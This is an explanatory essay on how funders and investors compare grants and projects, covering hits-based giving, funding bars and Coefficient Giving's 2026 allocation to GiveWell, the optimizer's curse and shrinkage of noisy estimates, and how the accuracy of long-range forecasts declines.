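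These seven cases show that hits happen, but not that hits-based giving has a high expected return. They provide some evidence about the benefit in Hewlett's formula, but little about the likelihood or the funder's contribution. A government might have paid for similar agricultural research a few years later, in which case Rockefeller's contribution was to bring the benefits forward.

The likelihood of a hit is unknown because people remember successes and forget failures, a problem called survivorship bias. Suppose a hit returns $1,000 per dollar and every other grant returns nothing. If one grant in 100 is a hit, the average return is $10 per dollar, but if one in 2,000 is a hit, it is 50 cents. The story of the successful grant would be the same in both cases, so we can't estimate the likelihood from it.

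Karnofsky acknowledged the problem but replied that the examples did not come from a huge number of possibilities, because their funders would have been on a short list of the most prominent donors in their fields even before they succeeded. This limits how many unsuccessful donors the examples could leave out. It does less to limit the number of failed grants left out, since a large foundation makes many grants.

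Peter Hurford proposed a better test in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* One version would add up the biggest successes of the ten largest foundations between 1975 and 2000, then divide the total by everything those foundations spent. Hurford offered $1,500, and later $2,000, for an answer, and a volunteer took it on. Hurford abandoned the project in August 2017 because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist usually started after 2000.

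Better evidence comes from Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), a fund that the US aid agency USAID set up in 2010 to test new ways of helping people in poor countries. The Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)* reports that nine of the 41 innovations DIV supported in 2010–12 reached more than a million people, and five of those had good data on their effects. Kremer (2023), in *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics*, estimates that DIV's share of the benefits from those five was worth $281m by 2019, compared with a cost of $16m for the whole portfolio. That is a return of at least $17 per dollar, even if the other 36 achieved nothing.

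Including the cost of every failure avoids the main effect of survivorship bias. Attribution is still a problem, because Kremer credits DIV with benefits in proportion to its share of the money spent developing each innovation, a method he says "does not get at counterfactual". Kremer is also DIV's scientific director and helped develop some of the innovations. Still, even if DIV's credited benefits were 17 times too high, the portfolio would cover its costs.

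The Global Innovation Fund's *Social Rate of Return* (2023) uses a similar method and finds that five of its 38 early innovations returned $5 for every dollar spent on all 38. This result depends much more on one project, radio messages about family planning, which accounts for $343m of the $582m in benefits that the fund credits to itself. The project's share is this large because the fund claims 65% of the messages' total benefit, compared with 10% for One Acre Fund, which supports small farmers. If the fund had also claimed 10% for the radio messages, the overall return would have been about $2.50 per dollar. The fund acknowledges that there is "no unique, correct way to allocate credit".

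Both funds' results support the claim that a few successes can make up for many failures, but they provide less support for funding ideas without strong evidence. DIV's innovations were more likely to reach many people if they cost little per person, built on existing evidence and involved academic researchers. DIV also paid for small pilots before larger trials, so most failures were cheap. The ratio covers only DIV's early awards, among the 327 investments it made before the US government dismantled USAID. DIV relaunched as an independent charity in February 2026, according to the Center for Global Development.

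### Benefits that are hard to price or measure

Many people object to putting a price on health or life. Funders can sometimes avoid doing so by comparing projects with the same aim. For example, Acumen, a fund that invests in businesses serving poor people, compared two ways of providing bed nets by counting years of protection from malaria. This method does not help a funder choose between projects with different aims, such as bed nets and schools.

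A funder that has to choose between different benefits puts a relative value on them even if it never writes one down. Coefficient Giving's example is a choice between raising 100,000 people's incomes by 10% for a year and preventing 1,000 cases of tuberculosis. If both cost the same and a funder chooses to prevent tuberculosis, it values preventing each case at least as much as a hundred of those income gains. Weinstein and a co-author argue that writing down such values exposes decisions "to challenge and revision". This is a good reply to the claim that the values are arbitrary, since a funder that doesn't write them down still uses them, but nobody can check them.

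Bruce Sievers, a former foundation director, raised a different objection. He argued that a focus on measurable outcomes can lead funders to overlook more important aims, and pointed to the environmental movement and the campaign for gay and lesbian equality, which philanthropists supported without calculating a return. Brest and his co-authors agreed that distorting a foundation's mission would be a mistake, but they had seen no sign of this and thought most funders measured too little.

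Their reply is only partly convincing, because the bias can arise without anyone intending it. DIV's analysis left out some projects on democracy and governance because their benefits were hard to price. This didn't matter for judging whether the portfolio had covered its costs, since including them could only have raised the benefits. But if a funder ranked projects by priced benefits alone, it would value these projects at zero and stop funding them. A rough estimate would be better than zero, and Hewlett's work on Nigeria shows that a funder can make one even for political reform.

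### False precision

Hewlett's estimate that 6,700 people would double their incomes for every $1m could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the benefit, likelihood and contribution were all half as large as staff thought, the total would fall from 200,000 people to 25,000. If all three were twice as large, it would rise to 1.6 million.

Brest and his co-authors accepted that the margins of error were huge, but argued that the estimate was still the best guess available and that there was no particular reason to expect it to be too high or too low. Coefficient Giving's warning about optimism and Acumen's experience both suggest that it may be too high, although Acumen's sample is tiny. Acumen had calculated the expected advantage over a charitable grant for only five or six of the investments it had exited by 2008, and a grant would have done more good than a few of these.

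A rough estimate can be good enough for a decision. Hewlett investigated strategies further if they scored at least 150 on an index that combined income with other benefits, and the Nigerian plan scored about 400. That estimate could have been more than double the true score without changing the decision. But if two projects score 400 and 380, the difference is meaningless, and staff should choose between them on other grounds.

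### What a little more economic progress is worth

A recent estimate from Coefficient Giving applies the same reasoning to benefits spread over generations. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, Clancy estimates the value of raising growth in United States income per person from 2% to 2.1% for one year. The country would stay about 0.1% richer than it otherwise would have been, because later technology builds on earlier technology.

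With income at about $90,000 per person, the gain is $90 each, or $30.6bn a year for 340 million people. Over the 25 years the average American has left until retirement, that is $765bn. Clancy assumes that medical progress also speeds up by 5% for a year, adding 0.005 years, or 1.8 days, to life expectancy. At $282,000 for a year of life, the low end of a US government range, the added life expectancy is worth another $479bn. The total is about $1.2tn.

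Only 4% of the income gain arrives in the first year, so a funder with a one-year horizon would count almost none of it. The simple calculation leaves out discounting, which makes the estimate too high, and income growth, which makes it too low because 0.1% of income becomes a larger sum as the economy grows. If incomes grow by 2% a year and the discount rate is 2%, these two errors cancel exactly.

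Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026) presents a fuller model that projects incomes and life expectancy over 300 years. The model values faster progress at the amount of cash, paid out today, that would make people equally well off without it. With its default settings, it also gives $1.2tn, but this agreement is weak evidence that the inputs are right, since both calculations share important assumptions. The simple estimate would rise to about $3.3tn if a year of life were valued at $1.5m, the top of the government's range.

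This figure is only the benefit term in a grant's expected return. Suppose a funder spends $10m on a campaign that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing this extra growth, and the campaign's contribution to that growth is 10%. The expected return is $12 per dollar. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the return is 12 cents. The funder would also have to subtract what the policy costs everyone else, which could be billions of dollars if the government has to spend more on research.

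## The best use of the money: comparing every project with the alternative

A funder should turn down a grant that returns $12 in benefits per dollar if the same money could return $20 elsewhere. An investor with unlimited money would never face this choice, because they could accept every project with a positive NPV. Economists use the term capital rationing for having too little money to fund every good project. Foundations always face it, since they can't borrow against the good they do. Companies face it when lenders refuse to lend more or when managers set a fixed budget.

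Suppose an organisation has $30m and three possible projects. Each project's value is the present value of its expected payoff.

| Project | Cost | Value | NPV | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | $10m | $25m | $15m | 2.5 |
| Q | $20m | $40m | $20m | 2.0 |
| R | $30m | $54m | $24m | 1.8 |

R has the largest NPV of the three, but P and Q together also cost $30m and have a combined NPV of $35m. The organisation could find the best set of projects by adding up the NPV of every combination that fits the budget, but thirty projects make over a billion combinations. It is quicker to rank the projects by value per dollar and fund them in that order until the money runs out.

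Q is the last project to get money, so it sets the funding bar at 2.0 per dollar. Even at Q's rate, $30m would produce $60m, which is $6m more than R is worth. If the budget doubles to $60m, the organisation can afford all three projects and the bar falls to 1.8. R is then worth funding, although its costs and payoffs have not changed.

Tuan points out that a benefit-cost ratio can change when an analyst treats an item as a saving instead of a benefit. If $5m of P's $25m benefit were a saving, subtracting it from the cost would raise the ratio from 2.5 to 4.0, while the NPV would stay at $15m. A funder with a fixed budget should divide by the amount the project takes out of that budget.

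### Equal marginal returns

Most programmes can operate with different amounts of money, so a funder also has to decide how much to give each one. Suppose one programme pays for policy research and another for bed nets. The table shows the benefit from each successive $10m.

| Spending | Policy research | Bed nets |
|---|---|---|
| First $10m | $100m | $35m |
| Second $10m | $40m | $32m |
| Third $10m | $15m | $30m |
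| Fourth $10m | $5m | $28m |

With $50m, the funder does best by spending $20m on research and $30m on nets. At that split, research returns an average of 7.0 per dollar, more than twice the 3.2 for nets. A donor with another $10m who relied on these averages would choose research and add $15m of benefit, whereas nets would add $28m. The average for research is high because of the first $10m, which the funder has already provided.

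The general rule follows from moving one dollar at a time. If a dollar would do more good in nets than the last dollar does in research, moving it raises the total benefit. The funder can keep doing this until the last dollar achieves the same in both. If b₁(x₁) is the benefit from spending x₁ on the first programme, and so on, the best division of a fixed budget satisfies:

b₁′(x₁) = b₂′(x₂) = … = λ

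Here b′ is a programme's marginal return and λ is the funding bar, the benefit that one more dollar of budget would add. A programme gets nothing if its first dollar would return less than λ. The rule assumes that each programme's marginal returns fall as it gets more money. The marginal returns in the table are only roughly equal because the money moves in blocks of $10m.

### Acumen's comparison with the best charity

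Acumen, a fund that invests in businesses serving poor people, made a narrower comparison. Before investing, its staff looked for the best charity doing the same work, a method they called the Best Available Charitable Option (BACO). In Carnegie Council's *Interview with Brian Trelstad* (2009), Acumen's Trelstad describes its investments as somewhat longer-term and riskier than a gift to a good charity. Acumen wanted to know whether its investments would still achieve as much per dollar as the charity.

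According to Tuan, staff estimated each option's net cost over five to seven years and its output. They counted only the part of a company's output that matched Acumen's share of its capital, and only poor customers. They then divided the charity's cost per unit by the investment's. A result above 1 meant the investment was the better use of the money.

One case was a $325,000 loan to A to Z Textile Mills, a Tanzanian company, to make long-lasting bed nets. The alternative was a grant of the same size to UNICEF for traditional nets. Acumen put the ratio at 52, assuming the company would repay the loan with interest and grow moderately.

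Loans can do well in this comparison because the investor gets money back. If Acumen recovered $260,000 of the $325,000, its net cost would be $65,000, and the loan would be five times as good as the grant even if both protected the same number of people. A loan repaid in full would look free, but Acumen couldn't use the money for anything else until it was repaid. Acumen allowed for this by applying a 25% discount rate to its investments. At that rate, $325,000 repaid after five years is worth only about $106,000 today.

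The result depends heavily on which charity the investment is compared with. A charity that gave away long-lasting nets would have been a tougher comparison than one that gave away traditional nets. The calculation also leaves out anything a company produces after the first five to seven years, so it undercounts the output of a factory that keeps running. It could also overstate a company's benefit if the company is simply taking sales from other businesses, which Innovations for Poverty Action's *Goldilocks Case Study* advised Acumen to consider.

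Acumen also had limited evidence on what its investments achieved. GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches and recommends charities, once considered Acumen for a grant and concluded that Acumen did not directly track the social impact of the organisations it invested in. Acumen later found that the money it invested in hearing aids would have done more good as a grant to buy hearing aids and send them overseas.

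To compare bed nets with other kinds of aid, a funder needs one unit that covers both health and income.

### Two funding bars in different units

Coefficient Giving compares each grant with giving the same money to people who earn $50,000 a year, which counts as 1x. It assumes that an extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income, so a dollar for someone who earns $500 a year counts as 100x. It values a year of healthy life at $100,000, so a health grant that saves one for $100 reaches 1,000x. Giving out cash could reach 1,000x only if the recipients lived on $50 a year.

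GiveWell's benchmark is the value of giving cash to people who live on $2.15 a day, adjusted for local prices. GiveWell (2026) counts doubling one such person's consumption for a year as one unit of value, and estimates that a dollar of cash produces about 0.003 units, or roughly $330 per unit. A programme six times as cost-effective as cash (6x) produces a unit for about $56.

Both organisations lowered their bars in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a cut from about 2,000x to about 1,000x in its global health and wellbeing work, and GiveWell went from 8x to 6x. GiveWell sets its bar so that it expects to have enough money to fund everything it finds above that level, and it lowers the bar when it expects more money. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) estimates that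 GiveWell's lower bar might lead to about $90m of extra grants in 2026.

Cash transfers may limit how far the bar can fall. GiveWell now estimates that the main programme of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives money to poor people, is three to four times as good as the benchmark, because new research found larger benefits. A grant at 6x therefore does only 1.5 to 2 times as much good as one to GiveDirectly. If the bar fell to 3x or 4x, GiveWell could give any spare money to GiveDirectly for as long as the programme could expand without becoming less effective.

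Converting between the two units takes some judgement. According to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), 9x in GiveWell's units is roughly 2,000x in Coefficient Giving's. To work this out, researchers at each organisation assessed some of the other's grants. Coefficient Giving rated GiveWell's grants only 11% higher than GiveWell did. But it rated its own grants, many of them for riskier work on policy and research, about three times as highly as GiveWell did.

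Coefficient Giving gave both teams' views equal weight and raised its adjustment for these differences from 1.18 to 1.6, an increase of 36%. It had also found that health made up about 77% of the benefits of GiveWell's grants, rather than the 50% it had assumed. Because Coefficient Giving gives health 25% more weight relative to income than GiveWell does, this added another 6%. Together, the two changes made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better.

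The new conversion puts GiveWell's 6x bar at about 1,330x, a third above Coefficient Giving's bar of 1,000x. The old one would put it at about 930x, slightly below. Whether GiveWell's last dollar does more good than Coefficient Giving's therefore depends on how much you trust each team's estimates. GiveWell gives these comparisons less weight than Coefficient Giving does, and calls its own cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough".

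### From $175m to $1bn

Coefficient Giving's support for GiveWell has fallen when its bar rose and grown when its bar fell.

| Date | Coefficient Giving's bar | Money for GiveWell's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,100–1,200x | $350m |
| 2023 | Slightly over 2,000x | $300m over three years |
| December 2025 | About 2,000x | $175m for 2026 |
| July 2026 | About 1,000x | $1bn for 2026 |

Berger and Oehlsen, two of the funder's leaders, explained in 2023 that its assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021 and that it had found better opportunities in other areas. Both changes raised the expected return a grant needed to get funded. The cut fell heavily on GiveWell for the same reason that, in the earlier example, reducing the budget from $50m to $30m would take the whole $20m from bed nets and nothing from research.

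GiveWell's returns fall more slowly because bed nets and medicines are easier to scale up than research or advocacy. Other donors also pay for many of its best opportunities, so Coefficient Giving's money tends to go to grants close to the bar. A small change in the bar can include or exclude many of these grants.

Coefficient Giving increased its allocation to GiveWell in July mainly to bring the two organisations' bars closer together. If the bars differ, a funder can do more good with the same money by moving some of it to the organisation with the higher bar. Moving $10m from grants at 1,000x to grants at 1,330x would save about 33,000 more years of healthy life. Coefficient Giving says it will consider raising its own bar or moving more money to GiveWell if GiveWell doesn't lower its bar further.

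Coefficient Giving also wanted to spend more overall in 2026, because it expects far more money for global health in later years, from Good Ventures, its largest funder, and from others. This reasoning applies the rule of equal marginal returns across years. If a lot of money arrives later, it will pay for the best opportunities then, and an extra dollar will achieve less than it does now.

Suppose in each year the best $500m of grants achieves 10x, the next $500m achieves 6x and the next $500m achieves 4x. A funder has $1bn to spend over two years and expects other donors to bring another $1bn in the second year. If the funder spends half its money each year, total spending in the second year reaches $1.5bn and the last $500m achieves only 4x. If it spends everything in the first year instead, that $500m achieves 6x.

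But if the other donors never arrive, the $500m would have achieved 10x in the second year. Ignoring investment returns, spending early gains 2x if they arrive and loses 4x if they don't. So the funder should spend early only if it thinks they are more than two-thirds likely to arrive.

Coefficient Giving acknowledges that the money may not come, because much of it depends on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets". Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, estimates in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that the OpenAI Foundation and donors from Anthropic have perhaps $400bn in philanthropic assets. If they spent 10% a year, that would be $40bn. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, replies that wealthy people have tended to give only 1–1.5% a year, which would be $4–6bn. He also says spending could be much higher than expected, because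 donors who expect AI to bring abundance soon may want to give their money away before then.

Other reasons also favored spending early. Charities need time to hire staff and expand into new regions, so funding them now could help them use larger sums later. Good Ventures has long preferred to spend faster. Coefficient Giving also thinks that advanced AI could make the world much richer and reduce the need for health aid, although it calls this a secondary factor.

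### When staff time is the limit

A large budget does little good if nobody has time to find good grants. The chief executive of Fortify Health, a charity that has received money from GiveWell, argues in *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* (2026) that a funder under pressure to spend quickly will favour large grants to large organisations. Small charities that experiment could then miss out on funding, and monitoring, which can be slow, could suffer. For example, it can take up to twelve months to measure whether fortified flour has reduced anaemia.

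Favouring large grants can be the right response to a shortage of staff. Suppose a grant officer has time to investigate either one $50m grant at 8x or five $1m grants at 20x. Any money the officer doesn't use goes to other grants at the bar. If the bar is 6x, the large grant adds $100m of value at GiveWell's benchmark (2 × $50m), while the small ones add $70m (14 × $5m). If the bar is 7x, the figures are $50m and $65m, so the small grants are better. So when a funder gets more money and lowers its bar, it has more reason to make large grants.

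This calculation leaves out what a funder learns from small grants and whether today's small charities will be able to use large sums later. The chief executive suggests reserving some money for smaller organisations, even if those grants do less good per hour of staff time. The chief executive's own charity could benefit, so they ask readers to give this view less weight.

GiveWell has expanded faster than some people expected. An employee replied to the article that many people had assumed it would make at most $500–600m of grants this year. In *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* (2026), GiveWell says it expects to make more than $1bn, up from $418m in 2025. It has also increased its research team from 38 to 79 people over two years. This growth is good evidence that GiveWell can approve more grants, but it will take years to learn how well they work.

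In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) doubts that a large funder can more than double its grants each year and argues for building several instead. Independent funders can correct one another's mistakes, and a charity that one of them rejects can apply to another. But they may compete for the same few experienced staff, and a harmful project needs only one enthusiastic funder to go ahead. Lewars runs a fund and an advisory firm that would benefit if donors took this advice.

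### Grants that are hard to divide

Ranking projects by value per dollar can fail when the projects are large relative to the budget. If the organisation in the first example had $40m, ranking would lead it to fund P and Q, for an NPV of $35m, and leave $10m unspent. Funding P and R would use the whole budget and have an NPV of $39m, even though Q is worth more per dollar than R. P and Q would still be better if the organisation could save the spare $10m for something that returns more than $1.40 per dollar.

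A real example of a very large project is a recent $276m grant to the Against Malaria Foundation for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Coefficient Giving (2026) is providing $212m of it, partly from the $1bn. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that the grant will prevent about 67,000 deaths and achieve about 16x, well above the 6x bar.

The estimate accounts for what would have happened without the grant. The grant pays for 92 million nets, but GiveWell expects it to add only about 46 million, at $6 each. The Global Fund, an international health financing body, would have bought and delivered many of the others. It is now expected to spend its $115m on delivery instead.

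However, 16x is an average, and it can hide weak spending, as a single proposal could at SmithKline Beecham. About $54m of the grant is for a second round of nets in five provinces, if the government's malaria programme and other partners agree. If that round achieved only 4x and the rest achieved about 19x, the grant would still average 16x, but the $54m would do more good elsewhere.

Donors can make a similar mistake when they see that GiveWell has funded a grant at 16x. Lewars notes in *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* (2026) that a donation to such a programme frees GiveWell's own money for other grants, some of them close to 6x. The donation's added impact may therefore be nearer 6x than 16x.

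In practice, Berger and Oehlsen wrote, Coefficient Giving mostly gives each programme an annual budget instead of funding projects from a single ranked list. Earlier promises to staff accounted for about 75% of its planned in-house spending on global health and wellbeing in 2024. Experts are more likely to join if they know they will have money to spend for several years. But this also means that the organisation makes some grants that fall below its bar while better ones elsewhere go unfunded.

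### Goals with no common unit

Some critics think the $1bn should have gone to other causes. *Eric Dalva's Quick takes* (2026) argues that donations to areas such as AI, biosecurity and American democracy have a much higher expected return over ten years. Others replied that Good Ventures was increasing its budgets in every area, so the money for GiveWell might not have reduced funding for the others. This only partly answers the objection, because even if every budget is growing, moving money to an area where the last dollar achieves more would do more good.

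It is hard to measure what the last dollar achieves in such different areas. A commenter on Berger and Oehlsen's post cites a 2016 Open Philanthropy estimate that campaigns for better treatment of chickens did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities, if a year of a chicken's life matters as much as a year of a human's. The campaigns did no good if chickens don't suffer in a way that matters morally, and more research on the campaigns could not settle which figure to use.

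Averaging the two views doesn't solve the problem. A funder who gives the first view only a 1% chance of being right would still estimate that the campaigns do 100 times as much good as GiveWell's charities. Unless the campaigns' returns fell very steeply as they received more money, almost all the funding would go to these chicken campaigns because of a view the funder thinks is probably wrong.

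Coefficient Giving instead divides its money between worldviews, meaning sets of beliefs about what matters and what counts as good evidence. It can then compare marginal returns within each one. This keeps it from staking everything on one worldview, but the method doesn't determine how many worldviews to include or how much each should get. Also, a funder that was confident in one worldview could do more good by that worldview's standards if it moved all its money there.

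The two leaders who announced the July decision disagree about whether diversification is a reason to fund GiveWell. Berger sees some extra value in having GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants alongside Coefficient Giving's hits-based ones. Otis Reid, who runs the global health and wellbeing work, thinks the comparison of funding bars already accounts for those benefits. By Coefficient Giving's own conversion, GiveWell's bar is a third higher than its own, so Reid can support the larger allocation without counting diversification. The disagreement would matter more if GiveWell's bar were slightly lower than Coefficient Giving's.

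## When the timeframe does matter: forecast error and ruin

A ranking by expected return is only as reliable as its estimates, which often get worse as the payoff gets further away. The investor also has to stay solvent until the payoff arrives. These are good reasons to consider the timeframe, but they don't justify a general rule against long projects.

### Why the winning estimate is usually too high

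Suppose a company compares three projects that are all worth nothing after costs. Its estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of $1m. At least one project will probably look profitable by luck, and the company will choose the one with the highest estimate. That estimate will be $0.85m on average, but the project will still be worth nothing. In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse.

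The problem shrinks when some projects really are better than others, but slowly. If the true values are $1m apart, the company picks the best project 73% of the time and still overestimates its choice by $0.54m on average. Smith and Winkler's original paper gave that figure as $0.22m, but they published higher numbers in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) after a consultant found a mistake in their simulation. More options make the problem worse. The best-looking of ten worthless projects would have an average estimate of about $1.5m, and the best-looking of a hundred about $2.5m.

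Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the company may be making a good choice but expecting too much from it. This is true if all the estimates are equally reliable, because correcting them all by the same proportion leaves the ranking unchanged. If some are much noisier than others, the company can also choose the wrong project.

### Correcting a noisy estimate

The usual correction combines each estimate with what the analyst knew about similar projects beforehand, called the prior. Suppose a foundation's past grants returned an average of $1 of benefit per dollar, with a standard deviation of $1. If both the true returns and the errors follow a bell curve, the best estimate for a new grant is:

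corrected estimate = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

The weight w is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a very noisy one. The table applies the formula to two grants.

| | Estimated return per dollar | Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the estimate | Corrected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant A | $10 | $3 | 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1 | 1 + 0.1 × 9 = $1.90 |
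| Grant B | $4 | $1 | 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 | 1 + 0.5 × 3 = $2.50 |

Grant A looked two and a half times as good as grant B, but after the correction B is better. A return of $10 would be nine standard deviations above the foundation's average, so a large error is much more likely than an extraordinary grant.

The result depends on how much returns really vary. If the standard deviation of past returns were $3 instead of $1, the corrected figures would be $5.50 for A and $3.70 for B, and A would be the better grant. A overtakes B once the standard deviation exceeds about $1.70. Donors who favour hits-based giving expect returns to vary widely, so they should trust a very high estimate more than donors who think most grants are similar.

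A company that runs thousands of experiments can estimate this spread from its own results. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) tests a correction of this kind at Meta and reports that it reduced bias more than existing methods did. Probabilities can need a similar correction. GiveWell checked its forecasts about its grants and found that it had been slightly too optimistic about outcomes it considered likely and slightly too pessimistic about those it considered unlikely. Moving its forecasts a little towards 50% would have made them more accurate.

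### When noise justifies a preference for near payoffs

Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, use the same formula to explain why a perfectly patient person might appear to discount the future. They assume that the error variance grows in proportion to the horizon. The weight on an estimate then becomes:

w = 1 / (1 + αt)

Here t is the number of years until the payoff, and α is the error variance each year adds, as a share of the prior variance. In one of their examples α is 0.1, which gives an estimate a weight of 0.5 if the payoff is ten years away and 0.1 if it is ninety years away. Those are the weights in the table, so grant B could be a project with a payoff in ten years and grant A one with a payoff in ninety. The foundation would be right to prefer the nearer payoff even if it gave future benefits their full moral weight.

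This correction differs from ordinary discounting because it moves an estimate towards the average, not towards zero. It would raise a grant's estimated return of $0.50 in ninety years to $0.95. A higher discount rate would lower that estimate, and would also reduce the value of payoffs that are distant but easy to predict, such as the known payoff of a government bond that matures in thirty years. By contrast, a company launching a new kind of product next month may have little idea how it will sell.

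According to Gabaix and Laibson, this apparent impatience fades as people get better at forecasting. A company that avoids distant payoffs because its estimates are poor may therefore gain more by improving the estimates than by shortening its horizon. The horizon matters more when forecasts get worse quickly the further ahead they go.

### How accuracy falls with distance

Forecasts of companies' sales and earnings can become less accurate within a few years. *Forecasting Revenue with its Customer-Base Drivers* (2026) tested sales forecasts for 966 companies and found that the average error rose steadily from one to four quarters ahead. *Noise in Expectations* (de Silva and Thesmar, 2021) compared stock analysts' forecasts of American companies' earnings with forecasts from statistical models. The analysts were more accurate than the models one year ahead but less accurate two and three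 years ahead, because the analysts' bias and random errors grew with the horizon.

Combining the analysts' forecasts with the model's reduced the average squared error by about 10% at the short horizon and by about a third at longer ones. Moving an analyst's forecast towards the model's is one way to apply the correction for noisy estimates, and it helped most where the estimates were noisiest. A company could likewise move its managers' forecasts towards a model's for projects that pay off late.

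Evidence on how accurate forecasts are over decades is rare, because someone has to record precise forecasts and then wait. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other well-informed people which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

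They used the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The benchmark in the table is a forecaster who knew how often such changes would happen but not where.

| Horizon | Nuclear weapons: forecasters | Nuclear weapons: benchmark | Borders: forecasters | Borders: benchmark |
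|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Errors more than doubled between 5 and 25 years on both subjects. Part of the increase has nothing to do with skill, because more countries change over a longer period. "No change" is therefore right less often, and the benchmark's error rises too. Compared with the benchmark, the nuclear forecasters did better at 25 years than at 5, while the border forecasters lost most of their advantage.

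Specialists in nuclear proliferation did particularly well. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the other forecasters. Specialists in border disputes did no better than anyone else.

This is encouraging but thin evidence. Only 47 people took part, and they spent about a minute on each country. All the nuclear changes came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, so we can learn little from the results about markets or technologies that change quickly.

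Forecasters can also get the arithmetic of long periods wrong. If a war has a 1% chance of starting each year, independently of other years, its chance of starting within a century is 63%. Most of Tetlock's forecasters who estimated a risk of at least 10% over five years raised their estimates too little for longer periods. An analyst can avoid this error by estimating the yearly risk and using it to calculate the risk over longer periods.

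Funders' own records don't yet show a clear decline in accuracy as horizons lengthen. Open Philanthropy's 2022 review of 743 scored predictions about its grants found no clear relationship between the two. But only 13% of all its predictions were about events four or more years away, and staff chose the questions, so they may have picked distant events that were easy to predict. *Time preference effects in forecasting*, a 2026 paper, reports a median horizon of 118 days for the forecasts it could score from the forecasting site Metaculus. Most of the site's long-term questions have no answer yet.

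People who forecast well over the short term may not do so over the long term, either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that someone can accurately predict whether an AI system will reach a given test score next year and still be poor at predicting when AI will match human intelligence. The second question is vaguer as well as more distant. Vague wording makes old forecasts hard to score, as Coefficient Giving has pointed out, and this is one reason people learn so little from them.

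### Using early results to predict late ones

Sometimes an investor can get information sooner without shortening the project. Doctors often judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink, because measuring survival takes years. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea by combining several early results into one prediction of the late outcome.

They tested it on a job programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. Its evaluators had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group, then followed both groups for nine years. The programme raised the average employment rate by 11.7 percentage points over the first six quarters, but by only 6.4 points over the full nine years. A funder who assumed that the early gain would last would have overestimated the nine-year gain by more than 80%.

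Athey and colleagues built the index using data on 13,725 people from three other Californian locations. They measured how people's employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first six quarters predicted their employment over nine years. They used this relationship to predict employment for everyone in Riverside, then compared the two groups' average predictions. The predicted gain was 6.1 points, close to the true 6.4.

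The method depends on three assumptions. Assignment to the programme must be random, or as good as random after adjusting for people's backgrounds. The early measures must capture every route by which the programme affects the late outcome. The relationship between early and late results must be the same in both groups of people. The second assumption is often doubtful. For example, smaller school classes could raise pupils' later earnings by improving social skills that test scores don't measure.

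Athey and colleagues could see that six quarters of data were enough because they already had the nine-year results. With only one quarter, the index predicted a gain of just 1.1 points. A funder starting out wouldn't know how long to wait, so Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of early measures that have worked for each type of programme. They regard the Riverside test as one entry.

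Online companies face the same problem on a shorter timescale. They usually test a change for days or weeks but care about its effect over months or years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that effects rarely switch between good and bad over time. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

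The size of an effect is less stable. In an experiment by the music service Pandora, the effect of showing more advertisements was sometimes more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Some effects have also reversed. When Facebook stopped filtering out low-quality posts for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

Imperfect early measures can still be worth using. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), based on the Netflix tests, suggests that the benefit of running more short tests can outweigh the greater reliability of long ones. This argument suits a company that can test thousands of small changes and reverse its mistakes. It is much weaker for a foundation that makes one large grant. Sigerson and colleagues still conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long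 experiment. Checking whether the early measures work also requires some long experiments.

### Effects that allow no defensible probability

Some distant effects have no early signs and no record of similar cases. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* argues that funders often can't realistically correct their estimates of such effects with a prior, and that it is a mistake to treat all uncertainty as precise probabilities. An analyst who has to invent both the estimate and the prior can combine them into a number, but learns nothing about the effect by doing so.

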